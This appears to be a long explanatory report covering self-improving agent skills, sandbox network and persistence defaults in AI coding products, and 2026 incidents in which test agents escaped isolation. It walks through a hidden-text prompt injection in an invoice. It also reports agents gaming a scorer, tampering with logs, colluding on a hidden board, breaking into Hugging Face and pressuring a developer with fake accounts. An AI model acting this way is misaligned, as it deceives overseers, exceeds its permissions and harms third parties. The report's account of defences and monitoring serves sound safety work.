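All three models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues attribute this to three problems: the second session never found some skills, writing skills interfered with solving the task, and some skills contained errors stated with confidence.

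The experiment is a harsh test of self-written skills because the first session never solved the task and so had no successful method to record, whereas Voyager saved a program only after it seemed to work. *SkillAxe* (2026) reports a much better result for a spreadsheet assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The model wrote 69 skills based on 200 training tasks. On 50 other tasks, the assistant scored 52% with these skills, far more than without them. A refined library of 22 skills gave the same score. Self-written skills can evidently help when a model writes them from many similar tasks, though spreadsheets are a narrow field. *SkillGenBench* (2026) found that models had difficulty writing reusable skills from software projects and long documents.

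### Rewriting the surrounding program

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for a system built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

The system started with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gave it instructions, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then took a programming test. It joined the archive if it could still edit code, even when it scored lower than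 its parent. The weights of the underlying models never changed.

On SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty tests OpenAI later documented, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used in the search, so part of its apparent progress was luck or overfitting to those problems. The SWE-bench score also comes from problems used in the search, so it may be inflated for the same reason.

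Some changes improved the agent's tools. The first agent could only view or replace a whole file, while later ones could edit a few lines. Other changes altered the procedure, for example by having the agent produce several solutions and a model choose the best. Producing several solutions uses more computing on each problem, which tends to raise scores on its own. The improvements carried over to other models to varying degrees. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of problems and the final one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%.

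Two further runs suggest why the method worked. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving code. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad edit made later progress harder. The archive avoided this by letting the search return to an older agent.

The agents could not change the code that managed the archive and chose the parents, and Zhang and colleagues left retraining to future work. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Later systems have fewer restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

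### Retraining and forgotten tools

A study of retraining shows how differently it behaves. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one type of problem after another. The models came from the now outdated OPT family and had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. Some learned to answer directly, and others learned to write a tool call such as ADD(23, 35).

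Tool calls were much easier to learn. Right after training on a problem type, the smallest models with tools often did better than the largest without them. But training on a new tool made models worse at using earlier ones. Huang and colleagues measured forgetting as the average relative drop from a model's best score, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. By this measure, models with tools forgot over 80% on simple arithmetic, over 30% on harder arithmetic and over 85% on a set of language tasks. Larger models forgot just as much. Mixing examples of earlier problems into training reduced forgetting by at least 70%.

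The tools had not changed. ADD still added correctly, but the model no longer wrote the right call. Adding a file to a library doesn't damage the other files in this way, although the right one can be harder to find in a large library.

### Whether a saved tool is knowledge

The argument that a saved tool counts as knowledge is based on behaviour. A model with a saved digit-sum function can answer questions it used to get wrong, and can do so again tomorrow. Most people would say that a pupil who improved like this had learned something. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the change is in the weights or in a file. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) uses "learning" in this sense when it describes continual learning as a cycle in which a model generates, stores and reuses skills.

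The objection is that a file does nothing on its own. For every new task, the model has to find the tool, trust it and understand it, starting from the same weights as before. Any of these can fail:

- **Finding.** In SkillsBench, some of the models never discovered the skills from the earlier session. Cai and colleagues had a model pick the right saved tool for each problem, and it succeeded 95% of the time, but it had only six to choose from.
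- **Trusting.** A model that accepts every saved result will repeat old mistakes, and one that rechecks everything gains little from saving. Huang and colleagues ask how a model should know when to trust a tool, and leave the question open.
- **Understanding.** With the same word-sorting function, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 98.3% of problems right and ada, a much weaker model, got 0.9%. Even GPT-4 sometimes closed brackets itself before passing a sequence to the function that was supposed to close them, which made the result wrong.

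A model can also fail to recall knowledge stored in its weights, since it may retrieve a fact when a question is worded one way but not another. But it doesn't have to find a file first or judge whether the file is reliable.

For example, a model working on a company's sales records saves "The returns column counts items, not orders" in a notes file. A week later, the surrounding software loads the note into a new session, and the model avoids a mistake it made the first time. By the behavioural argument, the model has learned. But an employee could have typed the same note with the same effect, and another model could have read it. If the software fails to load the note, the model makes the mistake again.

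The answer is different for a saved table of results. Suppose the model computes the digit sums of 2^1 to 2^10,000 and saves them. Looking one up takes one line of code, and the table needs little explanation. The behavioural argument is weaker here, because the model could already compute every entry and the table saves only a little time. Trusting the table is the harder problem, because if 1% of the rows are wrong, a check of ten random rows will miss the errors about 90% of the time. A table of last month's share prices would add more, since a program can't recompute outside facts, but it would also go out of date.

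It seems most accurate to credit the learning to the whole system of model, software and files. The system does better because of its earlier work, but the model's own stored knowledge does not change. Deleting a file removes what it added, so limits on how long files last can restrict self-extension. Copying the file can pass the benefit to a different model, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo used functions that GPT-4 had written. It is not easy to delete or copy something that a model has learned in its weights.

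### Errors in saved code

A mistake in a saved function can affect every task that uses it, whereas a wrong answer usually affects only one. A function that works for 80% of problems has a 51% chance of passing three random tests, the number that Cai and colleagues used. If it passes, it would get about 48 of the next 240 problems wrong. Rerunning the function doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake every time. A model that wrote a new program for each attempt would sometimes get a different answer, which might reveal the problem.

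Errors also spread when saved programs call one another, as Voyager's do. If each function has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all are correct is 67% for a program that relies on 20 of them and 36% for one that relies on 50. Checking programs before saving them helps, but Voyager's checker was itself a language model, and it made mistakes. In one case it did not count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the player had beaten a spider. That mistake only rejects a good program, but a bad program would enter the library if the checker judged a failed task to be a success.

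A wrong note can be harder to correct than a wrong function, because it may keep the model from gathering evidence against it. For example, a model that has noted that a chess engine is bad at tactics has little reason to try it in a tactical position. Notes and skills can also displace a stronger approach that the model would have used by default. Li and colleagues found that skills made results worse on 13 of their 87 tasks, in some cases for this reason. *SoK* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of the benchmark, reports a drop of 39.3 percentage points on one task that models already did well without skills.

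Reviewing saved code takes more work than reviewing a single answer. A reviewer can compare an answer with the question, but a saved function has to be right for inputs that nobody has thought of yet. The reasons behind the code may also be missing. In SkillsBench, the second session received the skills without the reasoning that produced them, and a person who opens the same folder months later doesn't have that reasoning either.

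Many skills contain no code. Of the 767,430 published skills that Li and colleagues could download, about 60% consisted of a single file of instructions. A test suite can run a script, but the effect of written instructions depends on how a model interprets them, which may differ from one model to the next. Security analyses cited in *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also found vulnerabilities and malicious patterns in skills already in use.

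Programs that rewrite themselves are probably the hardest to review. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated changes could make the code too complex for people to understand, and that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, the search could amplify unwanted behaviour from one generation to the next. They ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits, kept a record of every change and found no harmful behaviour. A reviewer can use that record to trace a fault to the edit that introduced it, but still has to work out how dozens of edits interact.

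## Network and persistence limits in released products

Developers use the word "sandbox" for environments that differ a lot in how long they keep saved programs and whether those programs can contact anything outside. Anthropic's code execution tool has no internet connection but can keep files for 30 days. OpenAI offers a hosted sandbox with network access on by default, but its coding agent, Codex, works offline unless someone changes the setting.

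### Four separate limits

Isolation from the host prevents code in the sandbox from reaching the rest of the computer it runs on, including other customers' files. Network access determines which other computers the code can contact and, in some products, which can contact it. Persistence means that files, processes or saved state remain after the task that created them ends. Caps on time and memory stop programs that run too long or use too much memory.

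A product can be strict about one of host isolation, network access and file persistence, and relaxed about another. If a sandbox is perfectly isolated from its host but has an open internet connection, a program inside can't read the host's disk, but it can send the user's uploaded files anywhere. If the sandbox is instead offline and keeps its files for a month, the files can't leave over the network, but a faulty function that a model saved today can still cause a wrong answer three weeks from now.

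Caps on running time, memory and disk space mostly protect the provider's hardware and the customer's bill. They do little for privacy, because code can copy a password in a few milliseconds. Google's *Code execution* gives a limit of 30 seconds, which would stop a search through every round trip of 20 cities long before the 190 years it needs to finish. Anthropic's tool has 5 GiB of disk space, and in one mode each block of Python can run for 90 seconds. Coding agents need more resources, so a cloud session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets roughly four processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk.

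### Containers, kernel layers and small virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. To open a file or start another program, a program has to send the kernel a request. The common kinds of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests.

A container is a group of ordinary programs that can access only part of the computer. The host's kernel gives them their own files, process list and network settings. But the container shares that kernel with everything else on the machine, so a serious kernel bug could expose the host and the other containers.

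A separate kernel layer, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that sits between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. It handles most of the code's requests itself and passes on only a limited set, so the code has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. The extra step can slow down programs that make many such requests.

A small virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, and the physical processor helps keep its memory separate from the host's. If the code inside crashes or takes over that kernel, the damage normally stays in the virtual machine. This separation is usually the strongest of the three, but it isn't absolute, because virtual machines still share physical hardware and the software that manages them.

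Product terms don't reliably indicate which of these a provider uses. OpenAI's guide to its code interpreter defines a container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". Anthropic calls its code execution tool's environment a container, and gives each Claude Code cloud session a fresh virtual machine.

When Codex runs on a user's computer, it relies on the operating system to restrict the commands it starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it uses Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which limits the files a program can see, and seccomp, which filters the program's requests to the kernel. By default, the model's commands can write only to the current project and to temporary folders. Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including two that can hold the agent's settings and skills, so the model needs permission to extend itself by changing those files.

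Isolation protects only what is outside the sandbox. OpenAI warns that if someone runs Codex in a container with Codex's own restrictions switched off, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials. A virtual machine with the same contents and network access would have the same problem.

### Defaults in six products

The table shows the documented settings for products on sale, as opposed to models still in training.

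| Product | Network by default | Allowlist | Lifetime | What carries over | Who can change the network setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI code interpreter | Guide gives no default | Optional, per container | Until 20 minutes without use | Files and variables until expiry, then nothing | Developer |
| Codex, cloud | On during setup, then off | Optional, with a preset list | Setup cached for up to 12 hours | Project files and installed packages | User, per environment |
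| Codex, user's computer | Off | Optional | No expiry for project files | Everything saved in the project | User, within any administrator rules |
| Anthropic code execution tool | Off | None | 30 days from creation | Files, and in some modes variables, if the developer reuses the container | Nobody |
| Claude Code, cloud | Allowlist only | On from the start | One virtual machine per session; setup cached for about 7 days | Results of the setup script | User, or an organization's Owner for shared environments |
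| Gemini code execution | No setting documented | None documented | 30 seconds of running time | Conversation text; no rule given for files | No setting documented |

OpenAI's guide to the code interpreter omits the default network policy, and Google's page lists no network setting at all. These gaps are awkward for developers who handle private data. OpenAI's *Containers* reference does list two possible policies, "disabled" and "allowlist", neither of which is an open connection. Google's sandbox may well be offline, since users can't install their own libraries, but the page doesn't confirm this.

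Software projects depend on packages from the internet, and Codex and Claude Code handle this differently. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that in Codex, a setup script written by the user, or an automatic installer, first fetches the packages with the network on. OpenAI then turns the network off before the model starts work. Claude Code instead lets the model connect to an approved list of addresses while it works, including the main package registries. A model in Claude Code can therefore install a missing package halfway through a task, while in Codex's default configuration the user has to add it to the setup script and start again. Codex's approach is stricter because the model has no connection while it reads unfamiliar material.

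A long allowlist restricts an agent much less than an offline sandbox does, because the user has to trust every address on it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three options for Codex users: a preset list of about 70 domains, an empty list to fill in themselves, or unrestricted access. Users can also limit Codex to the types of web request meant for reading and block those meant for submitting or changing data. Claude Code's default list has well over a hundred entries, including code hosts, package registries and several large cloud services.

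In both products, outbound traffic goes through a proxy, a separate server that can inspect and refuse requests. Anthropic routes Claude Code's requests to the code-hosting site GitHub through a dedicated proxy, and its requests to connected services through Anthropic's own servers. Both routes remain available even at the network level called "None", which blocks only ordinary requests from the session. A user who wants no outside contact at all also has to turn off the connected services and consider what the session can do on GitHub.

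Details like these change. InfoQ (2025) reported that Claude Code's GitHub proxy checked that the model uploaded code only to one configured branch (a parallel version of a project). Anthropic now states in its documentation that the proxy doesn't limit which branches the model can update, and advises customers to set that rule on GitHub. A security reviewer relying on the older description would now wrongly assume that the proxy restricts uploads to one branch.

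### Who can loosen a limit

Nobody can enable internet access in Anthropic's code execution tool, so a user cannot turn it on by mistake or because the model persuaded them to. In the coding agents, users decide whether to enable it.

On a user's own computer, Codex asks for approval before running a command that needs the network or editing a file outside the project. The user can also have a second model review these requests. Under OpenAI's default policy, this reviewer can approve low- and medium-risk actions, approves high-risk ones only with sufficient authorization from the user, and refuses critical ones. If the review breaks down, the action doesn't run. The reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, so anything Codex does within the sandbox runs without review.

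In Claude Code, an Owner, the most senior type of administrator, can create a shared environment with a short allowlist and make it the default. But an Owner cannot impose an allowlist on every member's personal environments, and a member who picks a personal environment gets that environment's settings. By contrast, in OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for agents, a developer can save a network policy in a template, and sessions that use the template can narrow the policy but not widen it.

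Changes also take effect at different times. A new network level applies to running Claude Code sessions within about a minute. This is useful if a user notices something wrong, but it means the level may change during a session.

### How long a sandbox lasts

A container in OpenAI's code interpreter expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI permanently discards its data. OpenAI recommends that developers treat the containers as temporary and keep anything important on their own systems.

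Anthropic's code execution containers expire 30 days after they are created, no matter how often they are used. Each request gets a new container unless the developer supplies the ID of an existing one. After about five idle minutes, the software saves the container's state, and it restores that state if another request arrives before the container expires.

Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* gives a sandbox lifetime of seven days, which restarts with every interaction. An agent used once a week could therefore keep its sandbox indefinitely, so for a model that builds up a library of saved functions, this limit is much looser than Anthropic's 30-day one.

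Claude Code saves a snapshot of the disk after the setup script runs, and later sessions start from that snapshot. It contains the installed packages but no running programs, so a database that the script started has to start again each session. Packages that the model installs during a session don't carry over to other sessions. Later sessions therefore keep most of the user's choices but few of the model's, which seems sensible.

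The model's work usually persists by another route. When a Codex task in the cloud ends, the user sees a list of the changes and can turn them into a pull request, a proposal to add them to the project. The changes can then last for years, but only after someone has had a chance to read them. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes also publish files from a particular output folder, and these copies remain available after the sandbox is gone.

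Several users or agents may share the same persistent state. For business customers, OpenAI shares Codex's cached setup among everyone with access to an environment. On Google's platform, agents that use the same environment ID share a sandbox. OpenAI advises developers who run their own environments to separate them by user or workload, because agents in the same environment can reach the same files and credentials.

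### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose an accountant uploads the company's payroll file to ask a model a question, then asks it in the same session to add up forty supplier invoices. One invoice contains white text on a white background, with instructions to send the payroll file to a web address. The accountant can't see this text, but the text-extraction software picks it up. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material a model will read.

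For the payroll data to leave, four things have to happen:

1. The hidden text enters the context window.
2. The model follows it as if it were a request from the user.
3. A program written by the model reads the payroll file.
4. The program connects to the address and sends the file.

Turning off the network stops step 4 even if the model has been completely fooled, which is this limit's main advantage. An allowlist stops step 4 only for addresses that aren't on it, so the protection depends on what the list includes. OpenAI advises users to allow the minimum that a task needs.

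Isolation restricts step 3. The program can read the payroll file because the accountant put it in the sandbox, but it can't read other documents on the accountant's computer or in another customer's sandbox. On a user's own machine, this protection depends on the settings, which may let an agent read more folders than it can write to.

Limits on persistence can also prevent step 3. If the accountant had uploaded the payroll file last month and the sandbox had since expired, there would be nothing to read. Deleting the model's notes also prevents a delayed version of the attack, in which the model copies the hidden instruction into its notes and follows it in a later session. A time cap helps little, because a payroll file for 200 people might take up 20 kilobytes, which an ordinary connection can send in a fraction of a second.

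None of the four limits prevents step 1 or step 2. The user's request and the invoice reach the model as tokens in the same context window, and although developers train models to ignore instructions in documents, the training doesn't always work. An offline sandbox would keep the payroll data safe, but the hidden text could still cause the model to leave an invoice out and give the wrong total.

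OpenAI's documentation describes a similar case. A user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the report contains an instruction to run a command that looks like a way to reproduce it. The command would also send the description of the project's latest change to a stranger's server. OpenAI keeps internet access off by default and provides an allowlist for people who turn it on, a response judged sensible by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. GitHub gives much the same reason for the firewall around its Copilot agent, but it cites unexpected behaviour by Copilot as well as malicious instructions, so the firewall is useful even when nobody is attacking.

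Passwords and access keys need extra care, because a thief can use them long after the session ends. Codex makes its stored secrets available to the setup script and removes them before the model starts working. Claude Code lets users store a key outside the virtual machine. The proxy adds the key to requests for approved addresses after they leave the machine, so it never appears in a file or variable that the model could read. Google's *Environments in Managed Agents* describes the same technique for agents on the Gemini API. Codex's method is simpler and safer when only the setup needs the key. The proxy is better for a task that must contact a private service throughout, though the model can still use the access the key provides.

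### Sandboxes sold to developers

Some companies sell sandboxes that developers can connect to any model. Their defaults are often looser, probably because the buyers want to install packages, call other services and run websites. Novita AI's *Internet access* guide states that internet access is on unless the developer turns it off. Outside computers can also reach a program in the sandbox through a public web address. E2B's *Sandbox* page includes internet access in its short list of features, along with running commands and editing files.

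ClickHouse, a database company, offers an agent builder whose code interpreter starts every run in a new sandbox with no network and no permanent storage. Files from one run reach the next only if the agent loads them again. This suits the tool's purpose of analyzing data that the user supplies. Oracle's code interpreter also has no external network access. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so developers can't tell from the format whether code can reach the network.

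Network defaults can differ even within one company. Environments for agents on Google's Gemini API have unrestricted outbound access, according to the documentation from spring 2026, while those on Google Cloud's platform for businesses have none until the customer writes an allowlist. Both can run Google's Antigravity agent. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes have outbound access by default, but Codex does not. A developer who moves an agent from one service to another can therefore give it outbound access without deciding to.

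Copying an allowlist from one product to another can change which addresses it allows. If an address is on both the allowlist and the blocklist, Novita allows it, but Codex on a user's computer blocks it. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes accept up to 100 exact names and require a separate entry for each subdomain, while Claude Code accepts a pattern that covers all of a domain's subdomains.

A setting may also have no effect yet. One provider's documentation describes a network setting for its code interpreter with the options "disabled" and "allowlist". According to a note there, the service accepts the setting and checks its format, but the company is still rolling out enforcement, and until it finishes, sandboxes keep the public internet access they had before. Selecting "disabled" produces no error message, so developers who haven't read the note won't know that their sandboxes are still online.

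Developers who depend on a limit should test it. Novita's firewall has to accept a connection before it can check the destination, so a blocked connection can look successful from inside the sandbox even though no data reaches the other computer. A test that looked only for an open connection would report a working block as a failure. Novita recommends looking for a real reply, such as a web server's status code.

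### Working without a connection

Most tasks that seem to need internet access can be done without it if the user or the provider supplies the necessary material in advance. For example, a user might want last month's sales converted into euros at today's exchange rate. The sandbox can't compute the rate, but the user can supply it along with the file of sales figures, and a few lines of Python can then do the conversion.

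The simplest solution is for the user to upload the missing material, such as a spreadsheet of exchange rates, or type the rate into the request. Anthropic's tool puts an uploaded file straight into the container. Google limits input files to what fits in the model's context window, so a very long sales table may be too large even though Python could handle it easily.

Libraries have to be installed in the sandbox beforehand. Anthropic's preinstalled set includes packages for charts and office documents. Google provides 37 libraries, including TensorFlow, for machine learning, and one for chess. If a task needs something else, the model has to use the installed libraries or write the missing function itself. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes are more flexible, because developers can list the packages they want and supply input files before the agent starts. They can then leave the network off during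 the task, as OpenAI does in an example where an agent adds a column of three numbers.

Developers can add a search tool that the provider runs outside the sandbox, which gives the model current information while the sandbox stays offline. For example, a search can put today's exchange rate in the context window as text, and the model can then copy it into the program.

That text may also contain hidden instructions, so a search tool brings back step 1 of the invoice case. Codex reduces this risk by searching a stored index of web results that OpenAI maintains, instead of fetching live pages, so an attacker can't change a page and have Codex read the new version moments later. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. The index may also lag behind the web, which matters for an exchange rate. Users can switch to live search or turn search off. If they give Codex full access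 to their computer, search becomes live by default.

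## Offline training and testing of unreleased models

Since October 2026, OpenAI has kept its most advanced models off the live internet while it trains them. The models use a stored version of the web instead, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. This is stricter than the rule for products like Codex, whose users can turn internet access on. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their rules after models broke into other organizations' computers during tests.

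### How unreleased models differ from products

Before releasing a model, a developer normally trains it to refuse dangerous requests and stay within the limits of a task. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models still in development may not have finished this training. Reinforcement learning can also make behaviour worse: if the scoring software accepts a trick, training makes the trick more common until somebody notices. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code.

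Testers also switch off some safeguards. If a model refuses to break into a computer, they can't find out whether it could. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives this reason for the reduced safeguards in the company's July 2026 tests.

Products surround a model with standing instructions, filters and software that reviews risky actions. OpenAI later measured the effect of some of these measures, using the same cybersecurity test that led to the July incident. ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

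The number of runs matters too. A person using a product starts one session or a few, but a developer may have thousands of runs going at once. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule in each run, there is about a 70% chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 1,200 independent runs. If that run can leave information for the others, many more may break the rule.

### The Hugging Face incident

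ExploitGym is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on it, mainly a research model that it did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and exchanged messages on a shared board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's research network. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They obtained some private data there, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

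OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and also noticed some forbidden internet access. When heavy agent activity caused an outage on July 4, the leaders who handled it didn't know about the board, and the tests resumed after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. The company connected it to the break-in the next day and announced its role on July 21.

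OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Published counts of the victims differ. Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported a total of four services on July 30. Nearly three weeks later, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported Hugging Face and four others.

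Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

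The investigators found that within four hours, the agents had a way of cheating that worked throughout ExploitGym. The agents then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheat, and even tried to tamper with logs. Most of the effort seems to have gone into finding out how the scorer worked, though stealing the answers would have been the more obvious motive.

OpenAI's account helps explain this. Some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, which states that a model must find the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. OpenAI's internal version checked only the flag. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

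OpenAI blames the incident on four patterns of behaviour: cheating for higher scores (known as reward hacking), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. The tasks that agents discussed on the board are evidence of persistence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. Some of this gap is expected, since an agent that solves its task has no reason to ask for help.

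Agents took on goals from other agents. In one exchange, an agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

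### Internet access by mistake and by design

*OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its past tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a configuration error in another company's test environment had left internet access open. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and had been told the exercise was a simulation.

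One of these models could not reach its fictional target and ended up compromising a real company's application. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that during part of the run, the model recognized that the account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, and stopped. Anthropic identified two recurring faults across the incidents: biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

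The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. Its tests ran from July 25 to 28. In a passage Willison quotes from its technical paper, AISI counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. 程 places the 19 actions in ten runs, which would be about one run in twelve. Both Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were involved.

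*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. It is harder to establish whether the model understood what it was doing. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) quotes reasoning in which an agent judged it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test.

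AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the three changes it made before restarting: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. It resumed most of its testing around October 1.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately.

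OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on August 18, when the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI stopped partly because of Hugging Face and partly because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a new version of the framework was under way.

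OpenAI's August rules require stronger isolation for anything that runs code written by a model, and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. The rules also changed the network around the sandboxes, with controls designed so that one compromised program or service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The July agents had benefited from services that many sandboxes shared, and OpenAI also began removing the vulnerable ones.

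Monitoring became compulsory during reinforcement learning and testing with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, the staff who receive the alert should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

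These measures did not prevent another incident on September 20. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”* (2026), APPSO's Chinese account of OpenAI's later disclosures, reports that researchers had given an internal model clues about a person's life and blog and asked it to identify the person. Its search tool produced no match. The model then found a way to contact a chatbot outside OpenAI's network. It asked the chatbot for the capital of France, received the answer "Paris", and also sent it the clues. The model never identified the person.

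The consequences were trivial compared with July's, but the researchers had not asked the model to test the network restrictions or do anything else related to cybersecurity. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of past incidents.

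For example, a safety case might claim that no model in a training run can reach the live internet. The evidence could include the results of attempts to break out, the share of runs that monitors cover, and a list of people authorized to stop the run. A reviewer could then look for gaps, such as a break-out test that used an older, weaker model. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft because each more capable model brings new complexity.

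### The rules since October

Anthropic ended live internet access for its internal evaluations on October 9, according to its post *Investigating unintended model actions*. OpenAI announced an offline environment on October 23. APPSO reports that the environment covers all reinforcement learning on the company's frontier models, the most advanced ones it is developing.

The two rules apply to different stages of a model's development. A test measures what a model can do, while reinforcement learning also changes what it will do later, including how often it tries to get around a restriction. OpenAI suspects that reinforcement learning contributed to the July incident in this way, because a training run used to produce the main model had reinforced searching for hidden files and evaluation code.

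On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* restated the company's three-stage approach: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. Sandboxes are the main protection during research. OpenAI adds alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protections against large-scale misuse when customers do. (Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend, including respecting the limits they set.) A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

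*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that at the research stage the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. It also describes a separate mechanism that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the August targets, up to an hour could pass between the first worrying sign and a pause, so an automatic stop is a large improvement. However, it acts only after the model has reached the internet, and a model can send a lot of text in a few seconds.

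Governments have started to work on common standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI plans to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal technical standards. AISI is not trying to impose requirements. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on its cybersecurity website.

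### What a model can do with an offline web copy

Customers use these models to find information and operate websites. Removing web tasks from training would avoid the problem, but as 程 points out, the training would then no longer resemble the work the models do after release. An offline copy of the web lets a model practise on stored or simulated pages instead.

OpenAI saved a large number of real web pages and built a search index for them. Suppose a training task asks when a museum opened. The search tool returns a list of saved pages, and the model opens one and finds the year without sending a request to the museum's website.

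The model can also run code and operate a computer during these tasks. Each task has its own permissions, which determine the files, tools and services the model can use. Agents with permission to work together can share certain resources, and everything else stays separate.

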